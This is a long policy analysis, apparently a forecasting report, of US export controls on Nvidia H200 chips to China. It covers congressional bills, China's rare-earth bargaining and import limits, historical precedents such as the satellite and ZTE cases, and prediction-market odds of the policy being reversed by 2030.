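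The White House, which helped to remove GAIN AI, has not publicly taken a side on this year's three bills. In July the news item on Banks's site suggested that their inclusion might force the administration to state its views, but reports of Scott's decision five months later mentioned no public objection. The silence could mean that Trump accepts a bill that mostly repeats his own limits, or that his officials prefer to argue in private. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that sales of older chips needed no further limits, which suggests that officials would resist a freeze on the H200 more than a ban on Blackwell.

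As of 4 December the negotiators had not released the final text, though Bloomberg expected it within days, according to Faisal. The chip measures now seem more likely than not to become law, because the remaining votes are on the whole defence bill, but GAIN AI is the reason not to treat their passage as certain.

The hearings will continue while Congress votes. According to the site that carried Faisal's report, the Senate voted to subpoena Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he fails to attend a 17 December hearing about Nvidia chips in China. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican who co-sponsored the April bill, plans to pursue an investigation of Nvidia even if it implicates Trump, according to a Political Wire headline.

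Trump could also stop the bill by leaving it unsigned if it reaches him late enough. This Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027, and if the defence bill reaches him after about 22 December, his ten days to sign or veto it will run past that date. Congress would then have no chance to override him, and Banks and Mast would have to introduce their bills again in the new Congress.

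## Beijing's bargaining over chips and its own limits on imports

The Chinese government can discourage US officials from tightening chip controls by threatening American industry's supply of rare earths. It can also stop Chinese companies from importing H200s, and since January 2026 this has probably kept more of them out of China than anything Washington has done. The import limits weaken the threat, because Beijing has little reason to carry it out over chips that it mostly blocks.

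### What each side can withhold

Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which manufacturers need for the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90 percent of it, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Since April 2025 Chinese exporters have needed a licence to sell seven of them abroad, including dysprosium and terbium. Chinese officials can slow deliveries just by taking longer to process applications, as BIS can with chips.

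In October 2025 China announced much wider export controls, covering five more rare earths, some of the technology and equipment for processing them, and certain battery and graphite materials. Foreign companies would also have needed a Chinese licence to export some products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. The US has long placed similar controls on foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

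Besides AI chips, the United States can bargain over exports of chip-design software, chipmaking machines and aircraft parts, over which Chinese companies go on the Entity List, and over tariffs. A truce over export controls can therefore leave out AI chips.

### Chips in the talks of 2025

President Trump raised tariffs sharply on 2 April 2025, and China introduced its first rare-earth licences two days later. The US ban on H20 sales to China followed on 9 April. US officials gave a military reason for the ban, so the timing does not prove that it was part of the trade war.

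Negotiators met in Geneva in May and cut tariffs for 90 days. US officials soon complained that China was slow to issue rare-earth licences, and Beijing objected to a BIS warning against using Huawei's AI chips. The United States then restricted sales of chip-design software and suspended jet-engine licences for COMAC. In London in June, the two sides agreed to undo most of these measures.

The announced terms did not mention the H20, and US officials had said that AI chip controls were not negotiable. But a month later the administration promised H20 licences. Lutnick tied the promise to rare-earth magnets, and Bessent described the H20 as a bargaining chip the United States had used in Geneva and London. The H20 was therefore probably an unpublished part of the deal.

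The next clash was over subsidiaries. The Entity List names particular companies, so a company on the list could often buy through a subsidiary that was not. BIS tried to close this gap on 30 September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which applied the same restrictions to any company at least half owned by companies on the list. China announced its wider rare-earth controls nine days later, and Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff.

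Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, and each side agreed to suspend its new controls for a year. The terms the White House published did not include licences for AI chips. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed chips, though not Blackwell, and that China would talk to Nvidia about buying chips.

Trump announced the H200 sales less than six weeks later. He wrote that he had told Xi and that Xi had "responded positively", but neither government announced a Chinese concession in return. Beijing does not seem to have given anything in exchange for access to the H200, so Trump or a later president could withdraw that access without breaking any published agreement.

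### Three meetings in 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the two governments then set up a Board of Trade to manage tariffs and purchases. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) does not list chip exports among the results of the May and September meetings. BIS was approving H200 licences until at least 11 May, but that is weak evidence of a bargain, because Beijing kept blocking imports of the chips after the visit.

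When Xi came to Washington in September, the two sides extended their truce by only two months. They left tariffs, rare-earth supplies and technology restrictions for the next round of talks, according to ChinaTechNews' *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). Bessent said that China had met its target for soybeans but was behind on a pledge to buy $17 billion of other farm goods. US officials also complained about rare-earth deliveries.

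Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but it concerns the technology's risks, not who may buy chips. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Limits of Trump and Xi's Photo-Op Summit* (2026), David Sacks, a fellow at the council (not the former White House AI adviser of the same name), found no consensus on any major geopolitical dispute.

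Critics in the US linked looser export controls to the negotiations with China, though the official results did not. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, said that Trump had "negotiated away our export controls", according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The White House replied that its export controls were the most rigorous in modern history. The H20 decision of July 2025 gives Schumer's charge some support. The H200 decision gives it less, because Trump approved that chip outside any announced deal.

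| Talks | Main result | Place of AI chip sales |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva and London, May and June 2025 | Lower tariffs, faster rare-earth licences | Not in the announced terms; US officials later linked the H20 to them |
| Busan, October 2025 | One-year suspension of each side's new controls | Discussed, but not in the published terms |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Board of Trade | Not among the reported results |
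| Washington, September 2026 | Two-month extension of the truce, AI safety channel | Technology restrictions postponed; Democrats said Trump was trading chip controls away |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Truce kept until January | Still in dispute, with no reported agreement |

### The November deadline and the remote-access rule

The main suspensions agreed in Busan were due to end on 9 and 10 November 2026. After a video call between negotiators on 6 November, both governments extended them to 10 January 2027. The US kept the Affiliates Rule on hold (BIS, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). China extended the pause on its wider rare-earth controls (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026) and its suspension of extra tariffs, port fees and measures against two groups of American companies (Ma, *China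 extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, 2026). China never suspended its licensing requirements for the first seven rare earths, so it kept some of its leverage.

If BIS does nothing by 10 January, the Affiliates Rule will take effect again. The January 2026 rule on the H200 has no end date, so a collapse of the truce would not by itself end H200 sales unless BIS also acted to remove that rule. A collapse would probably disqualify some buyers, though, because the H200 rule excludes Entity List companies and the Affiliates Rule would extend that exclusion to their subsidiaries.

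A week after these extensions, BIS issued its rule on renting chips abroad. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reported that Trump was on his way to China at the time. The next day, the Chinese foreign ministry said the rule ran counter to understandings between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry went further in a statement carried by Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), promising countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way".

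The ministry did not say what the countermeasures would be or when they would come. On 19 November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed to keep the truce until January, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Five days later, the commerce ministry made a concession by extending for two months its suspension of a general ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. These metals are used in chips and military equipment. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes a researcher at a Chinese government institute who called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility".

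Beijing may still care about the rule despite this mild response. Officials may have settled the metals extension before BIS acted, and with the truce running out in January, they may have preferred to raise the rule in the next talks.

### Whether bargaining protects access

One view is that Beijing's bargaining protects Chinese access to chips, because Washington expects retaliation if it cuts off that access. The best evidence for this is the Affiliates Rule, which BIS introduced to tighten export controls. China retaliated within nine days, and BIS suspended the rule about six weeks after publishing it. The Commerce Department's reluctance to add DeepSeek and other firms to the Entity List in June 2026 also fits this view.

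The return of the H20 in July 2025 fits less well. China's pressure over rare earths seems to have helped end the US ban on selling it the chip, but had not prevented the ban, which had already cost Nvidia billions of dollars.

The opposite view is that bargaining makes access fragile, because every new dispute gives one side a reason to renegotiate it. This fits the spring of 2025, when the US government suspended licences for design software and jet engines to gain leverage. It later restored them as part of a settlement. The H20 ban may have begun for military reasons, but by July officials were treating it as leverage too.

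Later disputes do not fit this pattern. In October 2025 the two countries came close to a full trade war, yet the United States did not change its H20 policy. In September 2026 it complained about missing rare earth shipments and farm purchases but did not threaten to change the H200 rule. Trade disputes have so far not led the United States to reopen that rule, but the rule is less than 11 months old and the truce has held throughout that time.

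The remote-access rule counts against both views. It came during a truce, not because of a trade dispute, and the prospect of retaliation did not stop it. This may be partly because it affects a small number of Chinese AI companies, while the Affiliates Rule threatened subsidiaries in many industries. If so, the rare-earth threat deters broad controls on Chinese business better than it deters controls on AI chips. The protection also depends on who is in office. According to Ng, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029.

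### How China controls imports

Chinese officials began to discourage purchases of the H20 almost as soon as the United States allowed them again. They acted in stages and mostly without publishing anything:

- On 31 July 2025 the internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20's security. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.
- In August officials reportedly told companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, and asked buyers why Chinese chips would not do.
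- In September the regulator reportedly told the largest internet companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D.
- In October customs officers reportedly stepped up checks for Nvidia chips at major ports.

These steps help to explain why H20 sales stayed so low after Washington lifted its ban.

Beijing treated the H200 the same way. The week BIS released its January 2026 rule, Chinese customs officials reportedly told shipping agents that the chip could not enter the country, and other officials told companies to buy it only when necessary. Beijing "deliberately restricted" purchases for months, according to *Game-changer?* (Feng 2026).

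In July 2026 Beijing began to allow some H200 imports. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers if they stated how many chips they wanted and why. The total might be below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), which is less than a quarter of the roughly 879,000 chips that BIS had approved by May. Nearly 200,000 chips would still be enough for five simultaneous runs of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example, if five companies could each get 39,000.

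ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in the first deliveries by mid-August, a tenth of what the United States had cleared them to buy, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Chinese regulators told the companies they could send other H200s to Hong Kong, which has its own customs system.

Hong Kong cannot supply enough power for most of the licensed chips, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so the 600,000 reportedly waiting there would need up to 420 megawatts, before counting cooling and the rest of the servers. If Hong Kong lacks that power, permission to keep chips there is worth much less than permission to import them into the mainland.

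A Chinese buyer needs approval from both governments, and their preferences differ. In the summer of 2026, Beijing was preparing to let DeepSeek buy H200s while US officials were considering whether to put the company on the Entity List. A forecast that multiplies the number of American licences by an average delivery rate would not account for these differences, because each government may approve companies that the other wants to refuse.

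Beijing's controls are also easier to change than American ones. Officials can open or close imports with a few phone calls, without publishing a rule or justifying the change to a legislature. Access could therefore return within weeks, but a company that receives one shipment can't be sure of receiving the next.

### Why Beijing limits purchases

The most common explanation is that Beijing wants to protect demand for Chinese chips. According to Reuters, the Financial Times reported that Beijing was keeping most H200s outside the mainland for this reason. Analysts quoted by Feng called the July approvals a "middle-ground solution" that would ease a shortage of training chips while Chinese companies developed their own. Shi Shenchang, an export-control lawyer in Shanghai, told Feng's newspaper that domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap soon.

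In 2025, officials publicly cited security as their reason for limiting imports. The internet regulator complained that someone could track or disable Nvidia's chips from abroad, and The Straits Times also mentions cybersecurity among the considerations in July 2026. The worry is reasonable, particularly as Congress is close to requiring tracking or inventory checks for exported chips, but it does not explain the quotas well. Officials who believed the H200 was dangerous would be unlikely to let Tencent and ByteDance, which handle the data of hundreds of millions of people, install 10,000 each.

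Some commentators see the refusals as a bargaining tactic. Beijing might hope to get a better offer by showing that it can do without the H200. Chinese officials reportedly asked in August 2025 for easier access to high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies need to make more of their own AI chips. That request supports the first explanation as much as this one, because it shows Beijing putting help for its own chipmakers ahead of access to finished American chips.

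Nvidia told reporters that its H200 licences had not attracted much interest, according to Roll Call. Low orders are hard to interpret, though, when Beijing has told companies not to order. Alibaba and its affiliates sought almost 950,000 chips through American licence applications, which suggests that there was interest.

Protecting domestic chipmakers is the motive that best explains why Beijing makes companies justify each purchase, allows enough chips to relieve a shortage but not to end it, and tolerates H200s in Hong Kong. If that is the motive, the number of American chips Beijing admits will depend on how fast Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers increase production. Beijing would have little reason to admit a 2023 chip like the H200 if they can meet most Chinese demand by 2028, but it might let in many more American chips if US controls on chipmaking equipment hold them back.

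### What the import limits mean for US policy

How much the United States gains from open sales depends on how many chips China buys. At $25,000 each, the 879,000 approved chips would bring in about $22 billion in sales and $5.5 billion from the 25 percent tariff. If Beijing lets only 200,000 into the mainland and companies buy no more than that, sales would fall to $5 billion and tariff revenue to $1.25 billion. Lutnick's argument that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology also fails if developers who cannot get the chips adapt their software to Huawei's instead.

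Washington would therefore lose little by formally reversing the policy now. It would give up small revenues and a commercial argument that Beijing has already undermined, and Nvidia would have few current sales to defend. Chinese retaliation also looks less likely than it was over the Affiliates Rule. China could hardly claim serious harm from losing a chip that its own customs officers turn back, and a US ban would push Chinese companies toward domestic chips without Beijing having to block their imports itself.

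Some risk would remain, because Beijing objected to the remote-access rule as a breach of the leaders' understandings and could say the same of a new ban on the H200. Its complaint would be stronger if BIS also cancelled licences for chips that Chinese companies had already paid for.

Beijing's import limits make reversing the US policy easier but also less urgent. Critics fear that H200s will strengthen Chinese AI, and they worry less while few arrive. Officials who want something to offer or withdraw in the next round of talks also have a reason to keep the rule. On balance, the limits probably make a formal reversal somewhat more likely, mainly because they leave fewer companies and less revenue at stake. If Beijing admitted several hundred thousand H200s a year, the policy would have stronger defenders because of the tariff revenue and Nvidia's sales, but its opponents would also have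 far more chips to object to.

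## What new presidents and Congresses have done with earlier export policies

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from 3 January 2027, and a new president will replace Donald Trump on 20 January 2029. In the 1990s Congress twice tightened export policies that a president of the other party had loosened, each time after reports that American exporters had helped foreign weapons programmes. New presidents are harder to predict. They have mostly kept the controls on China they inherited, and some waited well over a year before making a major change.

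### Commercial satellites

In 1988 the Reagan administration decided to let Chinese rockets launch American satellites. Exporters needed a licence from the State Department, which controls sales of weapons and related technology through its Munitions List. In 1996 the Clinton administration moved the licensing of commercial satellites to the Commerce Department, which has more reason to promote trade.

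The policy ran into trouble in April 1998, when the New York Times reported that the Justice Department was investigating two satellite makers, Loral and Hughes, according to *China*, a Congressional Research Service report (Kan, 2003). A Chinese rocket carrying a Loral satellite had exploded in February 1996, and the companies had allegedly shared their findings about the cause with China without permission. China's Long March rockets are closely related to its long-range missiles, so advice on the rockets could improve the missiles. Critics also pointed out that Loral's chairman had been the Democratic Party's largest individual donor in 1996.

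On 20 May 1998 the House voted 364 to 54 to ban all satellite exports to China. The Senate's defence bill contained no such restriction, and in September negotiators agreed on milder terms that returned licensing to the State Department, required an intelligence review of applications and told the administration to notify Congress of licences for most foreign launches. Clinton said he "strongly opposed" the transfer of licensing, and his national security adviser reportedly urged a veto, but Clinton signed the defence bill on 17 October.

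White House staff then reportedly drafted an executive order to keep a role for Commerce. The chairmen of six congressional committees warned Clinton not to violate the law, and in January 1999 the administration told Congress that no order was needed. The transfer took effect on 15 March. Congress had acted before the investigations were finished. Loral settled its case in 2002, and Hughes and its new owner, Boeing, settled theirs in 2003.

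The law changed only the procedure for satellite sales to China and did not ban them, but the sales still stopped. Clinton granted the last presidential waiver for a satellite export in 1998, and from September 2001 the Bush administration's sanctions over missile sales blocked exports completely. Kan found that China had launched no commercial satellites between 2000 and late 2003. Because of the sanctions, it is hard to say how much the law contributed to the halt.

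Congress kept the 1998 provision for 14 years. The defence act that President Obama signed on 2 January 2013 repealed it and let the president decide which department should license satellites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the President’s Reform Initiative* (2013). But satellites moved to Commerce licensing still could not go to China unless the president waived the ban for a particular export and notified Congress, as Inside Defense's *Satellite Controls* explains.

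### Computer speed limits

In the 1990s the government measured computer performance in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into tiers by risk. Military buyers in China, Russia, India and Pakistan needed a licence for computers above 2,000 MTOPS, and civilian buyers needed one above 7,000. The decision relied on a Stanford University study which argued that such machines had become impossible to control. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit agency, found that the study lacked the evidence to support this claim.

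The new rules left exporters to judge whether a buyer was civilian. In 1997 several of them shipped computers without licences to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that an American computer also turned up at a weapons research institute in Changsha run by the Chinese military.

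Congress responded 22 months after the loosening, in the defence act of 18 November 1997. The act required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to one of these countries. If Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. The president could raise the notification threshold, but only after justifying the change to Congress and waiting six months.

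This slowed the loosening but did not stop it. The licence threshold for civilian buyers in China rose from 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 to 28,000 in August 2000 and 85,000 in early 2001. In March 2002, President Bush, a Republican, continued his Democratic predecessor's policy by raising the threshold to 190,000, or 27 times the 1996 level. The reported reason was a new Intel chip that would soon be common in business servers.

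The law itself was harder to repeal. Clinton recommended in January 2001 that the next administration seek its repeal. In May 2003 the House rejected a repeal by 217 votes to 207, McLoughlin and Fergusson report. A year later, new desktop computers ranged from 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, well above the threshold Congress had chosen in 1997.

### ZTE in 2018

On 15 April 2018 BIS banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had broken the terms of an earlier settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American parts, so it almost shut down. Trump decided to lift the ban, and BIS ended it on 13 July, after 89 days. ZTE paid a $1 billion penalty and put $400 million in escrow, on top of $892 million in earlier penalties, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018).

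Senators from both parties tried to restore the ban on ZTE through the defence bill. Tom Cotton led an amendment forbidding officials to modify such penalties. *Van Hollen Announces Bipartisan ZTE Amendment on Defense Bill*, from Sen. Van Hollen's office, lists Chuck Schumer and Marco Rubio among the co-sponsors. The Senate passed the amendment, but negotiators removed it in July after the White House lobbied heavily against it. They kept only a ban on federal purchases of ZTE equipment.

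Some negotiators blamed an unfavourable cost estimate from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). A congressional source quoted in *Congress Caves to Trump in Fight Over China's ZTE* (2018) doubted this, saying Democrats had not fought hard and "were happy to use CBO as cover". Trump's decision has lasted, and a ZTE unit has since received approval to buy H200s.

The case is an imperfect parallel because the ban punished one company rather than setting policy for a class of goods. Still, it shows that a Senate majority may have little influence once negotiators meet in private.

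### Huawei's licences

The first Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, then licensed some suppliers to keep selling to it. By the end of 2020, Intel could supply it with laptop processors and Qualcomm could supply it with chips for 4G phones. President Biden took office in January 2021 and left these licences in place for more than three years.

On 7 May 2024, BIS revoked Intel's and Qualcomm's licences to sell to Huawei, with immediate effect (Alper, Potkin and Shepardson, 2024, *US revokes Intel, Qualcomm's export licenses to sell to China's Huawei*). It revoked eight Huawei licences that year. Officials needed no new law or rule, and a change of president does not explain the timing. Fortune (2024) describes political pressure on the administration to do more after Chinese companies made progress in chips.

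The revocation also cost the American sellers little by then. Qualcomm did not change its financial forecast for the quarter, according to Fox Business' *US blocks some Intel, Qualcomm exports to China over Beijing's objections* (2024). Nvidia would likewise lose little now if officials revoked its H200 licences.

### Control of Congress

The table sets the four cases against control of Congress when the attempt to reverse each policy succeeded or failed.

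| What the president loosened | Who controlled Congress | Attempt to reverse it | Time until reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer exports, January 1996 | The other party | Defence act, November 1997: partly succeeded | 22 months |
| Satellite licensing, 1996 | The other party | Defence act, October 1998: succeeded | About two years |
| ZTE ban, July 2018 | The president's party | Senate amendment to the defence bill: failed | Not reversed |
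| Sales to Huawei, 2020 | Divided | BIS revoked licences under the next president: succeeded | About three and a half years |

Congress prevailed over the president only when the opposing party controlled it. The GAIN AI Act fits this pattern, since a Republican Congress dropped it in 2025 after the White House objected. A plausible reason is that congressional leaders decide which provisions to drop from the final defence bill, and leaders from the president's party have more reason to drop those he dislikes. From January 2027 those leaders will be Democrats.

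The pattern is based on very few cases, and this year's defence bill may be an exception. If the chip measures become law this month, a Republican Congress will have passed them in its last weeks.

Elections did not cause the reversals of the 1990s either. Republicans had controlled both chambers since January 1995, before Clinton loosened either policy, and they acted only when exporters were caught up in scandals. The Democrats' victory in the midterms would therefore matter less for the H200 without the scandal at Nvidia. If Congress again takes about two years to pass a law after a loosening, as it did in the 1990s, a stricter limit would most naturally go in the defence bill due at the end of 2027.

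### What presidents kept from their predecessors

Biden kept the main controls on Chinese technology that he inherited, including the listing of Huawei and a 2020 rule that covered chips made for Huawei abroad with American technology. He then went much further, with the general chip controls of October 2022, tighter limits a year later, and restrictions on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. One measure of the difference is US exports of chipmaking equipment to China, which grew from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell to $4.2 billion by 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

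Biden left some gaps in export controls open. Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, and BIS never put Honor on the Entity List, so Honor could resume working with American suppliers.

Trump at first kept most of Biden's export controls. In his first months back in office, he added 42 Chinese organisations to the Entity List and required a licence to export the H20. BIS did drop one major rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying. Biden had issued it five days before leaving office. The older limits on chips like the H200 lasted until December 2025, more than ten months into Trump's term.

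Whether a new president keeps the H200 rule may depend less on the rule's age than on whether anyone in the new administration wants to put effort into the policy. New presidents may tend to discard unfinished rules and leave established ones alone, which would favour the H200 rule, since it will be three years old by January 2029. But the 2022 controls were also three years old when Trump loosened them.

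The direction of policy changes has been more consistent than their timing. From 2018 to mid-2025, presidents of both parties mostly tightened controls on China's access to advanced chips. Trump has loosened them since, in his second term, and a successor of either party might tighten them again. But the tightening trend is fairly recent, as Clinton and Bush both spent years loosening limits on computer exports.

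The next president will take office just over 23 months before the end of 2030. Biden took more than 20 months to issue his first general chip controls. A successor who moved at that pace would act in October 2030, too late to affect much of the decade's AI training. Trump restricted the H20 after 79 days, and a successor who moved that fast would act in early April 2029. Restricting the H200 would also take less work than Biden's controls did, because a new president would only have to restore an old policy.

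A president who disliked the sales might not need to formally reverse the policy. The first H200 licences will probably expire about eleven months into the new term, and officials could end access to the chips by letting them lapse and issuing no more.

### The Congress that meets in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. They took at least 258 of the 435 House seats (AP, *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992*, 2026). An election-night count showed them with 53 of the 100 Senate seats, including two independents (Newsroom America, *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check*, 2026).

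These majorities are large enough to pass a bill in the House but not to overcome Trump alone. If every Democrat voted for a ban on H200 sales, it would still need:

- 7 Republican senators to end debate
- 14 Republican senators and up to 32 Republican representatives to override a veto

That is about 30 percent of the Republicans in the Senate and 18 percent of those in the House. Such numbers looked unattainable a year ago. After the scandal broke, many Republicans signalled support for tighter controls, possibly enough for a veto-proof majority, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026). Senator Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, said his party's interest might fade if Trump pushed against a bill, but he expected the investigation of Nvidia to continue anyway.

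Trump has already shown that he will use his influence to help Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Nvidia had ruled out Huang's return, but Trump intervened to have him reinstated because he feared that Huang's removal could sink the stock market, according to *The Nvidia scandal is Elizabeth Warren's moment* (Curi, 2026). Nvidia has its best-connected advocate back, but Huang now has to spend much of his time in Washington answering questions about smuggling.

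Congress can also put pressure on the administration through the annual bills that fund it. In 1998 Congress required notice before the Commerce Department spent money on processing satellite licences for China. Five years later the State Department's funding bills still carried a similar condition, with 15 days' notice. A Democratic Congress could set the same kind of condition for H200 licences. Trump could veto that too, but he would risk a fight over funding a whole department to protect a small trade.

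### Votes and statements by future leaders

Recorded votes on AI chips are still rare. The clearest come from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act in January and 42 to 0 for a version of the Chip Security Act in March, according to Roll Call. Both votes show bipartisan support for more oversight, but neither was a vote to ban the H200.

A vote commits a politician more than sponsoring a bill does, and a statement commits them least. The table separates what some influential figures have done from what they have said.

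| Politician | Role | Formal acts | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuck Schumer, Democrat | Senate majority leader from January 2027 | Co-sponsored the ZTE amendment and the MATCH Act | Trump must "draw a hard line" with Xi |
| Elizabeth Warren, Democrat | Expected chair of Senate Banking | Co-sponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act | Legislation should set chip policy, not talks with China |
| Gregory Meeks, Democrat | Expected chair of House Foreign Affairs | Questioned Huang in private in December | The Nvidia investigation will continue in 2027 |
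| Tom Cotton, Republican | Chair of Senate Intelligence until January 2027 | Led the ZTE amendment and the Chip Security Act | China gets chips through smuggling and remote access |
| Marco Rubio, Republican | Secretary of state since January 2025 | Co-sponsored the ZTE amendment | In 2018, accused China of stealing more American technology than any other country |

Schumer beat Chris Van Hollen for Senate majority leader on 1 December, according to ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). The contest made little difference to chip policy, since both had sponsored the ZTE amendment. As leader, Schumer will decide which bills reach the Senate floor.

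Warren's new post as chair of the Banking Committee probably matters more, because she would set its agenda on export controls and could pursue subpoenas, including for members of Nvidia's board. Under its Republican chair, the committee has already subpoenaed Commerce Secretary Lutnick (Carter, 2026, *Senate banking committee subpoenas Howard Lutnick*), and he has agreed to testify. The investigation therefore does not depend on Warren, but she is likely to pursue it for longer.

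Meeks is looking more directly at how the H200 policy came about. He notes that Nvidia gave $25 million to Trump's White House ballroom project a month or two before Trump allowed the sales. Huang told House investigators that the donation and export controls were unrelated. Meeks also says that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, called the 25 percent payment to the government "illegal and unconstitutional" when officials first proposed it, according to ABC News' *‘This is only the beginning’* (2026). Huang responds that the payment is now a regulation, not a revenue share. The committee has not released the transcript. If it supports Meeks, opponents of the tariff will have useful evidence, but they will still need someone willing to sue.

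Meeks told ABC News that ending the war with Iran comes first, so the House may not act quickly.

It is harder to predict what the 2028 candidates would do, because their earlier positions may reveal little. Rubio, a possible Republican nominee, fought Trump's decision on ZTE from the Senate in 2018. He has since served as secretary of state under Trump, who opened H200 sales, and his department can review each licence. Kamala Harris, a possible Democratic nominee, was vice-president when the Biden administration wrote the 2022 controls, but that is weak evidence of what she would do in 2029 about the H200, which will be a much older chip by then.

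The next president's party is a better guide to whether the policy will be reversed than any candidate's past remarks. Democratic leaders in Congress have attacked the H200 policy as a concession to China, so a Democratic president would face pressure from allies in Congress to end it. A Republican successor would hear from both sides, because Cotton and Jim Banks favour strict controls, while Nvidia and perhaps Trump would defend the sales. A Democratic victory in 2028 should therefore raise the estimated chance of a formal reversal more than a Republican victory would.

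### Where the precedents mislead

AI chips lose their value much faster than satellite technology did. The 1998 satellite law still mattered enough to argue over 14 years later. By January 2029 the H200 will be more than five years old, and a new president may see no reason to ban a chip that Chinese companies no longer want. The policy could then stay in place because no one bothers to change it, with almost no effect on Chinese AI.

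The computer limits are a closer match in this respect, but the pressure to loosen chip limits may be weaker. Ordinary office computers kept exceeding the computer limits, so the whole computer industry wanted them raised. Large AI chips go mostly into data centres, so BIS can leave a limit of 21,000 TPP in place for years without affecting many other products.

Today's scandal also differs from the one in 1998, when Loral and Hughes got into trouble over work connected with licensed exports and Congress responded by changing the licensing. The case against Nvidia mainly concerns Megaspeed's rentals and suspected smuggling, so Congress can respond by requiring tracking and restricting rentals while leaving licensed H200 sales alone, much as BIS did in November.

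Beijing now turns away most H200s, so Congress has less to react to than it did in the earlier cases, when Beijing did not turn the goods away.

Finally, the four cases are well known because people fought over them. They leave out the many routine BIS changes that no later Congress or president undid, so they make reversals look more common than they are across export policy as a whole. This bias matters less for the H200, because its sales have been in dispute since the week Trump announced them.

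## Estimating the probability of reversal through 2030

The historical cases show who might end H200 sales to China and when, but there are too few to show how likely that is. Few published forecasts exist, and none of those below covers the whole period to 2030 or concerns the survival of the January 2026 rule. The estimate here therefore rests on a simple model and judgement, which together suggest about a 60 percent chance that the United States formally reverses the policy before the end of 2030, counting brief reversals.

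### Published forecasts

Prediction market contracts pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 65 cents implies a probability of about 65 percent. The closest contract to this question, on the American market Kalshi, covers whether H200s will reach mainland China before 2027. Its implied probability jumped from 7 to 79 percent on 19 May 2026, according to Octagon AI (2026). It was 65 percent on 3 June, according to ClearMarket's *Will Nvidia H200 chips be delivered to China before 2027?*, but only about $5,300 had been traded in total, so one or two people could have moved the price.

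The first H200s arrived that summer, so the traders who bet on delivery were right. But Kalshi's market would resolve Yes if even one chip reached the mainland (chips that stayed in Hong Kong did not count), so its price did not indicate whether large deliveries would follow.

Traders have also bet on whether Congress will pass a law on AI chip export licensing. In May 2026 the odds of one passing that year fell from 42 to 29 percent in three days, according to Prediction Hunt's *AI Chip Export Licensing Drops to 29%*. A Polymarket contract had attracted four traders and $41, according to Struct. It pays out only if the law gives Congress a fixed period in which to block exports, as the AI OVERWATCH Act would. In *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China*, BISI, a British research institute, saw a "realistic possibility" that the act would pass the House but meet resistance in the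 Senate. These forecasts are out of date, because leaders of both chambers have since agreed to include the act in the defence bill.

The exact terms of a question can matter more than the forecast. Manifold's *NVIDIA blocked from selling H20 chips to China at August end?* (2025) let users bet play money on a ban on H20 sales. A single valid licence was enough for a No, even though China "largely rejected" the chip, according to Axios' *Trump opens door for Nvidia in China* (2025). RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls* (2025) excluded controls aimed at a single country, so a new ban on sales to China alone would not have counted.

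Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 November 2023, will the US impose new export restrictions* (2023) was about unlicensed sales of the A800, an earlier Nvidia chip for China. A new licence requirement would have been enough to resolve the question as Yes under its wording, even if BIS had then granted every licence.

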